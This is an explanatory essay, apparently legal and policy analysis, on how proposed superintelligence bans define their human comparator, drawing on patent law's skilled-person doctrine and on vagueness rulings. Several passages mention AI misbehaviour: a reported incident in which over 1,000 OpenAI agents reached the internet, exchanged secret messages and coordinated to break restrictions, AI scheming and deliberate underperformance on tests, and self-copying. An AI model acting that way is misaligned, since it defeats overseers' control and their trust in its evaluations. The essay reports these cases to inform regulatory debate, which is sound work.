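U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence".

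The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23. It now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The difference between matching people and beating them could be large. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence, a theoretical kind of AI that could equal human reasoning (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill as summarized on September 3 would have banned both kinds of AI.

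The comparison with people may rarely decide a case under this bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both. By their own account, the bill would cover existing systems whether or not they beat people at most tasks.

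"Greatly accelerate" needs a baseline too. Reason cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. METR specified its comparison period, but a regulator applying the bill would have to choose one.

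A year earlier, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 2938. Under this bill, AI is superintelligent only if it has three characteristics at once, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
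- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The bill doesn't ban such systems. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program. The program would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely, and would propose responses. A vague comparator does less harm in this bill because building a system above the threshold wouldn't by itself break the law.

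British MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. A campaign group drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's test, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The test is based on a system's power over those authorities, regardless of its general intelligence.

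The fourth proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but its limits don't depend on that description. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track chips and computation, so nobody would have to compare a system with a person.

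The table sets these definitions, as their sponsors published them or as reporters described them, beside patent law's.

| | Which people? | What date? | Which tools? | Which tasks? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Humans in general | Not specified | Not specified | Most domains or tasks | A new federal department |
| S. 2938 | Humans in general | Not specified | Not specified | Most domains or tasks | Congress, with Energy Department test results |
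| UK bill | "Relevant human authorities" | Not specified | Presumably those the authorities have | The authorities' functions | Courts, if someone is prosecuted |
| Draft treaty | Humans in general, in the introduction only | Not specified | Not specified | All cognitive tasks | An international body, which applies the computing limits instead |
| Patent law | Workers of ordinary skill in one field | Just before the filing date | Those in routine use | Arriving at one invention | An examiner, board or court |

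### Filling the gaps

"Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a typical professional, the best specialist or all of humanity working together. An average adult can't read an X-ray, so a system could exceed that comparator while making mistakes that no radiologist would make. Under patent law, the comparator would be a working radiologist. Elsewhere, S. 2938 similarly requires the people who try to break a model's safeguards to have "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Its drafters could name the relevant people because they knew what threat the test addressed.

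The tasks are harder to specify, because what counts as "most domains or tasks" depends on how somebody lists them. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks in ten fields, 60 of them in software, mathematics and translation. A system that beats people at only those 60 tasks exceeds them in most tasks but in only three of the ten fields. It arguably qualifies, since the wording is "domains or tasks", but it might not if the regulator merged some of the programming tasks.

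Patent law sets the date for its comparator by the patent application, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could provide a similar document. According to Roll Call, the new department's rules would require companies to submit plans before developing a system and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. If the law fixed the comparator on the day a company submitted its plan, the company would know the standard before it paid for training. Nobody in the comparison group could have used the system, because it wouldn't exist yet.

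The law could also limit the comparator's tools to those in routine use on that date. The regulator would need evidence of which tools people in each field used and how well they worked with them. In patent cases, the two sides supply such evidence and each has a reason to find weaknesses in the other's, but these incentives would be different under a superintelligence law.

### Developers would want a stronger comparator

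Companies that want patents argue for a less capable skilled person, because a more capable one would find more inventions obvious. Under a superintelligence threshold, a more capable comparator is harder to beat, so the law prohibits fewer systems. An AI developer would therefore argue for a team of the best specialists with the best available AI as the comparator.

Errors that make patents too hard to get would therefore make superintelligence too easy to build. Crouch complains that courts increasingly credit the skilled person with knowledge that real workers lack. In a patent case, this leads to a cancelled patent and more competition. Under a superintelligence threshold, the same practice would allow systems that outperform real professionals.

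Hindsight bias might also favour developers. People who have seen an AI system solve a problem may come to think that a good engineer would have solved it too, and so overestimate the comparator. This is only a guess, because Mandel's experiments tested judgments about inventions, not AI systems.

It's less clear who would argue for a weaker comparator. A company accused of infringing a patent has a direct financial reason to attack the patent. A rival AI developer might want the leading system banned, but it would soon have to defend its own system against the same comparator. The government would probably have to argue for a weaker comparator itself or pay outside groups to do so.

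Developers would also hold much of the evidence. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). The department would not learn from these how well the developer's own engineers work with unreleased models. In patent law, keeping such tools secret leaves the skilled person weaker than some real researchers. Under a superintelligence threshold, a developer might choose to disclose its best engineers' results to raise the comparator.

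A patent owner who argues for a very unskilled comparator risks losing the patent for teaching that person too little, and a similar risk could restrain AI developers. Both the sponsors' summary and S. 2938 cover systems that someone could "easily" modify to become superintelligent, and whether a modification is easy depends on who is making it. Suppose a law used the same people as the comparator for both superintelligence and ease of modification, as the European Patent Office uses the same skilled person for its two tests. A developer who argued that ordinary engineers with AI are extremely capable, to keep its system below the threshold, would then also be arguing that those engineers could easily make the modification.

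The skilled person fits a superintelligence law most naturally where the test is what an ordinary worker could readily make from something that already exists. Courts have long experience with that question.

### One system, three comparators

Suppose a law prohibits any AI system that outperforms professionals at most of 100 listed tasks, as assessed by independent judges who don't know who or what produced the work. Testers compare a new system with three groups of professionals: one working without AI, one using the best model that was on public sale a year earlier, and one using the new system itself.

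| Comparator | System better | Equal | Professionals better | Verdict if the system must exceed | Verdict if it need only match or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 82 | 5 | 13 | Prohibited | Prohibited (87) |
| Professionals with last year's public model | 44 | 15 | 41 | Allowed | Prohibited (59) |
| Professionals with the new system | 4 | 38 | 58 | Allowed | Allowed (42) |

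One of the tasks is to find ten errors in a small company's accounts. The system finds nine. An accountant without AI finds six in the time allowed, and one using last year's model finds nine. An accountant using the new system finds all ten, because they notice that the system has misread a handwritten invoice. The system's result is therefore better than the first accountant's, equal to the second's and worse than the third's.

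The choice between "exceed" and "match or exceed" changes the result only when the system under test is compared with professionals who have last year's model. Ties become common when people already have AI that is almost as good as the system.

The comparator could also move after a ban. Suppose the law bars the sale of systems that "match or exceed" professionals using last year's public model, and a system that scores 59 is banned. If a foreign company then releases an equally good model, the professionals in a test a year later would be using something like the banned system. The banned system's score would fall to about 42, and it would become lawful even though it hadn't changed.

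A country that bans superintelligence on its own therefore has little control over a moving comparator. Patent law avoids this problem because it judges each invention as of a fixed date. A superintelligence law could do the same for each system, but it would then prohibit one system while allowing an identical one whose developer submitted its plan later.

### When people use the system under test

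The bottom row of the table is circular. A professional who has the system can always hand in its work unchanged. If *S* is the quality of the system's work and *H* is the quality of the work of a professional who uses it well, then

*H* ≥ *S*.

However powerful a system is, it can exceed its own users only when they overrule its correct answers, as the professionals in the example did on four tasks. A law that prohibited only systems that exceed their own users would therefore prohibit almost nothing.

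"Match or exceed" gives a more useful result, because *H* equals *S* when the person adds nothing. In the example, people improved on the system's work in 58 tasks and added nothing, or made it worse, in 42. A regulator worried about losing human control might want to know this number. But it measures whether people improve the system's work, and someone who can't do that may still be able to stop the system.

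Patent law prevents the most obvious kind of circularity by ending the skilled person's knowledge at the filing date, so that it doesn't include the invention. A superintelligence law that fixed the human comparator's tools at a date before the tested system existed would likewise prevent the comparator from using that system.

It would not exclude a very similar predecessor. Suppose a developer releases ten versions in a row, and each beats professionals using the previous version on 45 of the 100 tasks. None exceeds its comparator on most tasks, so all ten are lawful, even if the tenth would beat professionals without AI on 99. A developer could plan its releases this way, or it could happen just because the developer improves its product every few months.

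Abbott's prediction that everything will become obvious has the same structure. Once ordinary professionals have a superintelligent system, no equally capable system exceeds what they can do. Abbott doesn't think the end of patents would be a disaster, but a superintelligence law would stop working just as the systems became most powerful.

The British test handles people's use of AI better. If police and regulators get better AI, they become harder for a hostile system to overpower, so the comparator should rise. The exception is when they rely on the system under test, because a government that uses a model to defend itself against that same model is less secure than a test of its defences might suggest.

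### One invention or many abilities

An obviousness case concerns one invention, and it still took an examiner and three courts to decide whether a car pedal was obvious. A superintelligence case could involve a hundred skilled persons, each with their own field, qualifications and tools. A regulator would then have to combine the results. Patent law has no method for this, because an invention never has to be non-obvious in most fields.

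Speed also matters little to obviousness, since even slow and expensive work can be routine under *Pfizer*. Suppose a system writes computer viruses no better than a skilled criminal, but a thousand times faster. A court that asked only whether a skilled person could have produced each virus would find nothing unusual.

The number of AI agents and people being compared also matters. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. A test of one agent against one professional could easily miss the danger of a thousand agents cooperating. Traficonte and Armstrong's proposal to replace the skilled person with a team would help only if the law also specified how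 many copies of the AI system to compare with that team.

### Judging a system in advance

A patent examiner judges something that already exists, using a fixed written description. A superintelligence ban is meant to apply before anyone builds the system. If a regulator waits until a system can take the test, the developer has already created what the law was meant to prevent. The precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the training limits in the draft treaty are attempts to act earlier.

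Much of patent law's best evidence also comes from past events, such as competitors' failed attempts or an industry's long wait for a solution. A system that a company has only proposed has no such record, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from earlier models. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

Even a finished system may mislead its testers. S. 2938 directs the Energy Department to look for behaviours including "scheming", which covers an AI system hiding its true capabilities. Patent law has not had to deal with this problem. The parties to a patent case may exaggerate or conceal things, but an invention such as Engelgau's accelerator pedal cannot deliberately underperform when a court examines it. If an AI system deliberately loses on 30 tasks that it could have won, choosing the comparator carefully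 won't reveal that.

### The cost of a mistake

A wrongly granted patent does limited harm, and a court can cancel it. Scher and colleagues argue that a mistake about superintelligence could lead to human extinction. They think humanity could probably survive other disasters AI might cause, such as wars or attacks with engineered diseases, but not AI systems capable enough to disempower it permanently.

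The difference affects how sure a regulator should be. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss if the regulator allows a dangerous system, and *C* the cost of prohibiting a safe one. Allowing the system has an expected cost of *pL*, and prohibiting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Prohibition is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If prohibiting a safe system is as bad as allowing a dangerous one, the regulator should prohibit a system when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If allowing a dangerous system is 999 times worse, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to prohibit it. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

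Courts make no such adjustment when they decide whether a skilled person would have found an invention obvious. A superintelligence law could make one by prohibiting a system that beats professionals at 30 of 100 tasks instead of more than half. It could also require the developer to prove that the system is below the threshold. American courts presume that a patent is valid, so copying patent procedure too closely could protect the developer instead.

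Caution has drawbacks too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI, burdening industry and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a pause, even one of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar has said he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. If *C* includes cures that arrive decades late, it isn't small. People who disagree about *L* will also disagree about where the threshold should be.

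### Is the doctrine worth borrowing?

The best argument for borrowing the skilled person is that someone has to decide which people a machine is compared with. If legislators don't, a regulator or judge will have to do it later, while considering a particular company's system. A few lines borrowed from patent law would remove much of the uncertainty. For example, a statute could define the comparator as "professionals with the usual qualifications in each occupation on the department's list, using the tools in routine use there on the day the developer submitted its plan". The department would update the list and hear evidence from the developer and an appointed opponent.

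Like the wording of the 1952 Act, such a clause would not go out of date when a company released a new product. It would also bar the comparator from using the system under test. And some of the harm from superintelligence may well depend on the gap between machines and people. A system is probably less dangerous if engineers with good AI tools can check its work.

The best argument against borrowing the doctrine is that other dangers don't depend on that gap. A model that can help design a biological weapon doesn't become safer when accountants and translators get better software, but a moving comparator would still raise the threshold. The law would then allow more dangerous systems for a reason unrelated to the danger. This argument is strong for weapons and hacking, and weaker for the loss of human oversight. It supports testing directly for specific harms, as the British bill does with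 its "relevant human authorities" and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does with some of its precursor traits.

Freezing the comparator at, say, 2026 would prevent this relaxation and the problem of gradual releases. A regulator could record how well professionals performed that year with the tools they had, then use the results indefinitely. But by 2036 almost every useful system might exceed that record, and the law would then have to prohibit ordinary software or make exceptions for it. Fixing the date would also give up the moving comparator, the feature that made patent law seem relevant.

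Scher and colleagues avoid the human comparator by limiting computation, but their limit needs updating too. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. New training runs of that size would be illegal under their treaty, but they would fall below the 10²⁵ operations that, according to Stan, would trigger the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause, and below the 10²⁶ in S. 2938. As algorithms and data improve, training with 10²⁴ operations produces more capable models, so a fixed limit on computation also becomes more permissive over time. The draft treaty lets its members change the limits. To choose a new one, they would have to find out what models trained with different amounts of computation can do, perhaps by comparing them with people.

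## Could a criminal ban rest on so vague a comparator?

A criminal ban could probably use a human comparator, but not one as loosely worded as the Sanders and Casar bill's. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. They tolerate more uncertainty in patent law, where it isn't a crime to misjudge what a skilled person would have found obvious. The safest design would punish a simple act, such as training a large model without permission, and leave it to a regulator to compare AI systems with people.

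### Losing a patent or going to prison

A company whose patent is held invalid for obviousness loses the right to exclude competitors, which can cost it a lot of money, but it broke no law by applying. Even infringing a valid patent is not a crime in the United States, although the infringer may have to pay damages.

Under the summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September, people who violate the ban or try to get around it could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary compares this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the introduced bill allows sentences of up to 20 years in some cases and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled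 Congress.

According to Reason, the prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the bill's precursor traits, and deployment inside a company would count. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An investor might therefore need to know whether a system is prohibited.

By contrast, S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying with its testing program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Those fines could ruin a small company, but the duty to take part depends on how much computation the developer used in training. The developer can measure that, so it would not be fined for misjudging human ability.

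### The rule against vague crimes

The U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law breaks this rule if it is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or sets so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. Another statute required at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. It counted as violent any crime involving conduct that presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury". One of Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To classify it, judges had to ignore what Johnson had done, imagine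 the "ordinary case" of that crime, and estimate how risky that case would be.

The Court found that this method gave judges no reliable way to identify the ordinary case or to decide how much risk was enough. It had tried to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases since 2007, and lower courts still disagreed about it.

The bill's comparison with people leaves similar gaps, and Mandel found that patent law's obviousness standard does too. Johnson avoided the longer sentence because of such gaps, but patent courts have applied the obviousness standard for generations despite them.

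The bill's sponsors have a good reply, because the Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. An AI system is real, and testers can compare its work with that of real people. The more closely a ban follows such a test, the less it resembles the clause in *Johnson*. If drafters borrowed the skilled person from patent law and left judges to imagine what that person could do, the vagueness problem would return.

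A criminal law can be valid even if it relies on an imaginary comparator. Juries convict people of negligent homicide by comparing them with a reasonable person. But jurors have spent their lives around more and less careful people, while few have any idea how well chemists, accountants and translators do their jobs, let alone how to combine those levels of skill into one standard.

The ban could still be unconstitutionally vague even if some future system plainly outperformed everybody at everything. In *Johnson*, the Court rejected the theory that a vague provision is constitutional merely because it clearly covers some conduct.

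### What patent law requires of its own wording

Patent law has its own rule against vagueness, which applies to a patent's claims. *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014) concerned a patent for a heart-rate monitor on exercise equipment. The user gripped a bar with two electrodes for each hand, mounted in a "spaced relationship", but the patent gave no distance. The Federal Circuit had been upholding claims unless they were "insolubly ambiguous", and it upheld this one.

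The Supreme Court rejected that test as too lenient. It held that claims, read together with the rest of the patent and its history in the patent office, must inform skilled readers "with reasonable certainty" about the scope of the invention. The Court accepted that some uncertainty is unavoidable if inventors are to have enough protection. When the case went back to the Federal Circuit, that court upheld the claim again, because a skilled reader would have understood that the electrodes had to fit under one hand without being so close together that they worked as a single electrode.

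*Nautilus* is a poor guide to a criminal ban for two reasons. First, a patent's reader is a specialist who can use technical knowledge to interpret unclear words, whereas a criminal law must usually be clear to ordinary people. Second, it is fair for a patent owner to bear the consequences of unclear words the owner wrote, but an engineer accused of building superintelligence would bear the consequences of words Congress wrote.

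But the gap between the two standards is smaller than it looks. AI developers are specialists too, and they employ lawyers. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court said that a criminal regulation, too, need only be reasonably certain. A trucking company had sent an explosive liquid through the Holland Tunnel, where it blew up and injured about 60 people. The regulation required drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", which the company argued was too vague. The Court upheld the regulation and saw nothing unfair in making someone who "deliberately goes perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" risk crossing the line.

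Supporters of a ban could say the same of companies that announce they are trying to build superintelligence. The argument is weaker for a company making a better coding assistant, which may come close to the prohibited level without trying to build superintelligence.

### Matters of degree and guilty minds

Criminal law often punishes people for misjudging a matter of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives in the turpentine trade argued that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, was too vague to enforce as a criminal statute because it prohibited only undue restraints of trade. Justice Holmes rejected that argument, writing that the law "is full of instances where a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, as a jury later estimates it. Whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or an accident can depend on how dangerous the act was. The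 Court still reversed the convictions, because of errors in the jury instructions.

*Nash* helps the sponsors defend the words "most" and "exceed". It helps less with "human", because that word leaves unclear what to measure, and someone who carefully estimates the wrong thing has no defence.

A requirement of knowledge or intent can also make a vague law fairer. One federal statute bans drugs "substantially similar" to those already on a prohibited list. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a seller knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it substantially similar to a listed drug. The Court noted that such a requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

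A superintelligence law could likewise require proof that developers had seen test results in which their system beat professionals at most tasks. This would protect developers whose system turned out more capable than they had reason to expect. The requirement wouldn't help a developer who knew every score but not which professionals or tasks the law meant.

A recklessness requirement protects developers much less. People are reckless if they knowingly disregard a serious risk, and under an unclear ban almost any leading developer knows of a serious risk that a court will call its next model superintelligent. A vaguer definition therefore makes it easier to accuse a developer of recklessness.

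### Would the ban cover AI that people already use?

The most immediate criticism of the bill's definition is that, by the sponsors' own account, existing models already have its precursor traits. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether AI "greatly" accelerates AI research, but points out that the bill's alternative, "automate", has no such qualifier. The bill also defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might cover much ordinary progress in computing.

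Casar said in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) would be a priority in the next Congress. A shorter bill wouldn't necessarily be clearer. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The sponsors' public statements don't settle the comparator either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". That compares the machine with the best person alive, while the bill refers to human performance in general. On the day Sanders wrote this, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court would go by the statute's text, not either man's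 remarks, but if a senator and an AI executive can't easily say where a new model falls, an engineer can't be expected to know.

Congress may ban a product that millions of people use if it says so clearly, so covering existing AI does not by itself make the bill unconstitutional. The sponsors might also intend the bill to reach that far. The constitutional danger is that the words cover so many systems that prosecutors in effect choose which developers to charge, and *Johnson* forbids such arbitrary enforcement.

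### Ball's objections and Tegmark's answer

The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* is a late 2025 debate between Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose Future of Life Institute had organised a public call for a ban. Ball argued that any statutory definition of superintelligence would also ban systems that people want. Ball's example was an AI that has largely solved mathematics, compresses a century of science into a decade, speeds up AI research, and is better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening humanity.

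Ball predicted that in practice lawmakers would simply ban the model after next, allowing GPT-6 but not GPT-7. Researchers would also have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe. If only one authorised group could do that, that group would have a dangerous monopoly.

Part of Ball's example had come true by late 2026, given AI's results in mathematics. The sponsors' definition could well cover a system with all the abilities on Ball's list, so the objection to the wording is strong. It is less clear that such a system would be harmless. Coding skill also helps with breaking into computers, and the OpenAI agents that got around the company's restrictions in July 2026 needed plenty of it.

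Tegmark answered that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Legislators would define the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause them. Tegmark's analogy was thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule against drugs with that effect wouldn't cover the next drug, which might damage the kidneys instead, so regulators ask for trials that measure all the side effects. Tegmark also cited nuclear power, where a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before building a reactor.

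Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check specific things, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody yet has an equivalent list of checks for general-purpose AI. Ball also feared that a regulator with such broad powers would block models because they threatened jobs, under pressure from industries that wanted to avoid competition.

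Tegmark's design makes vagueness less of a problem, though neither debater dwelt on this. If the offence is releasing a system without approval, developers know whether they have approval, just as drivers know whether they have a licence. The regulator still has to make a difficult judgment about safety, but a developer that fails to satisfy it is refused approval rather than sent to prison.

Somebody must still decide who has to apply. Tegmark suggested covering any system that some plausible experts think could cause harm. That is too vague for a criminal law, because experts disagree about nearly every model. Ball was willing to support a requirement if someone could state it as a specific technical test that a model passes or fails. The two positions are compatible if a measurable feature determines who must apply and a regulator decides what happens next.

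### Banning the steps that come before

A ban only on AI that causes human extinction would come too late, because nobody could prove a violation while there was still a court to hear the case. Legislators who want to act earlier need to prohibit something that developers must do or build before AI can cause that outcome.

Nuclear and missile controls rely largely on measurable quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the diversion of that much. Its inspectors can weigh plutonium without having to judge whether it could end civilisation. Governments in the main missile-control arrangement are especially reluctant to export rockets that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

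The bill's precursor traits follow this approach but lack the numbers. Roll Call lists them as the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A program that bluffs at poker has the second of these traits. A clearer law might prohibit a system that copies itself to an outside computer without help in at least five of 100 attempts on a published test. A developer could then run the test to find out whether a system is prohibited.

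But precise rules are easier to evade. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered certain rifles with at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without them. An AI developer could likewise train a model to stay just under a legal limit, so that it copied itself in only four of 100 attempts, for example. The nuclear comparison also makes AI limits seem better grounded than they are. Physicists knew how much plutonium a bomb needed before anyone wrote rules about it, but nobody knows which abilities, in what amounts, lead to superintelligence.

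### A regulator that sets the test

Congress could keep the human comparator and let a regulator publish which occupations, tasks, tools and margin apply. The Sanders and Casar bill already provides for a department with an advisory board and rulemaking power. Drug law offers a precedent for attaching prison sentences to a regulator's list. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law letting the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances.

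The patent offices' record gives some support for having a single regulator. In the study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, most conflicting results came from differences between the offices' standards rather than mistakes. A single regulator with one published test would avoid such differences within its own country, though it would still make mistakes.

Patent history is a worse guide to updating the test. When the Supreme Court held in *KSR* that the skilled person has ordinary creativity, the change applied to patents that companies already owned. But Congress cannot punish conduct that was legal when it occurred, and the Supreme Court held in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) that courts cannot do so by unexpectedly broadening a criminal statute. A regulator that tightened the superintelligence threshold would have to give developers notice, and probably time to shut down or modify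 systems that had been lawful.

Congress could also collect evidence before it defines the crime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises S. 2938 for taking this approach. Waiting for evidence would produce a better test, but it is little use to someone who thinks a dangerous system is only a year or two away.

### Advance rulings

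A developer could ask the regulator whether its plans were legal. The Supreme Court considered a similar opportunity relevant to vagueness in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). It upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold drug paraphernalia, partly because businesses can be expected to read the law in advance and may be able to clear up doubts by asking the authorities. But the penalties there were civil fines, and the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

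Patent examination is a kind of advance ruling, and such a ruling can be wrong if the examiner lacks important information. In *KSR*, the examiner allowed a patent on an accelerator pedal without seeing the most important earlier design, and the courts invalidated the patent years later. A wrong ruling on an AI system would need different treatment, because the ruling would be worthless as notice if the government could prosecute a developer who had told the truth and followed the approved plan. The regulator could instead keep the power to order the developer to stop, and disobeying that order would be a crime.

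Patent experience cannot show whether officials would predict a model's abilities correctly, because a model might acquire an unexpected skill halfway through training, whereas an invention doesn't change during examination. Speed is also a concern, because an AI developer could release several new models in the time a patent application usually waits for an examiner.

### An expert panel

A panel of specialists could judge the comparison better than a jury. Patent law has tried this, since Congress requires the judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to have scientific ability as well as legal knowledge. Yet Eisenberg observed that the Federal Circuit reverses the board about as often as it reverses trial courts. The two reversal rates are only roughly comparable, because the board and trial courts hear different cases and the Federal Circuit defers to them differently. Mandel's experiments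 are also discouraging, because people judged obviousness no better in groups than alone.

The panel would also need experts on AI and on dozens of occupations. Many of the people who know most about AI work for the developers or have campaigned against them. Tegmark would exclude anyone with money at stake, leaving fewer experts to choose from.

A panel also can't replace the jury in a criminal trial, because the jury must decide every element of the offence. If the statute made it a crime to build a superintelligent system, jurors would have to decide whether the system was superintelligent, whatever the panel thought. If the statute instead made it a crime to keep running a system after the panel had listed it and the developer had received notice, the jury would only have to decide whether the developer kept running it. The developer could challenge the listing separately, before anyone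 faced prison.

### Computing power as a trigger

The amount of computation used in training is the most measurable of these options. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would take about

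6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is just above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Sanders and Casar bill would treat a system as advanced AI. The developer can do this calculation before it rents any chips, so the threshold gives it better notice than any comparison with people could.

Patent law uses bright-line rules for its simpler questions. An American inventor who publishes an invention has one year to apply for a patent, and an application filed a day late usually fails. For the harder question of obviousness, the Supreme Court in *KSR* refused to rely on a rigid test because it could protect inventions that any competent engineer would have made. This suggests using a computation threshold to decide who must undergo closer review, and human judgment to decide the result.

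Patent law doesn't help us decide where to set the trigger or predict how long it would remain useful. Some developers would stop just short of it, and others would find ways to get more capability from the same computation. A company could also run thousands of copies of a model that falls below the trigger. Regulators could add other triggers, such as a published hacking test or the number of copies running at once. Each would need its own method of measurement, which developers would have to know before they started.
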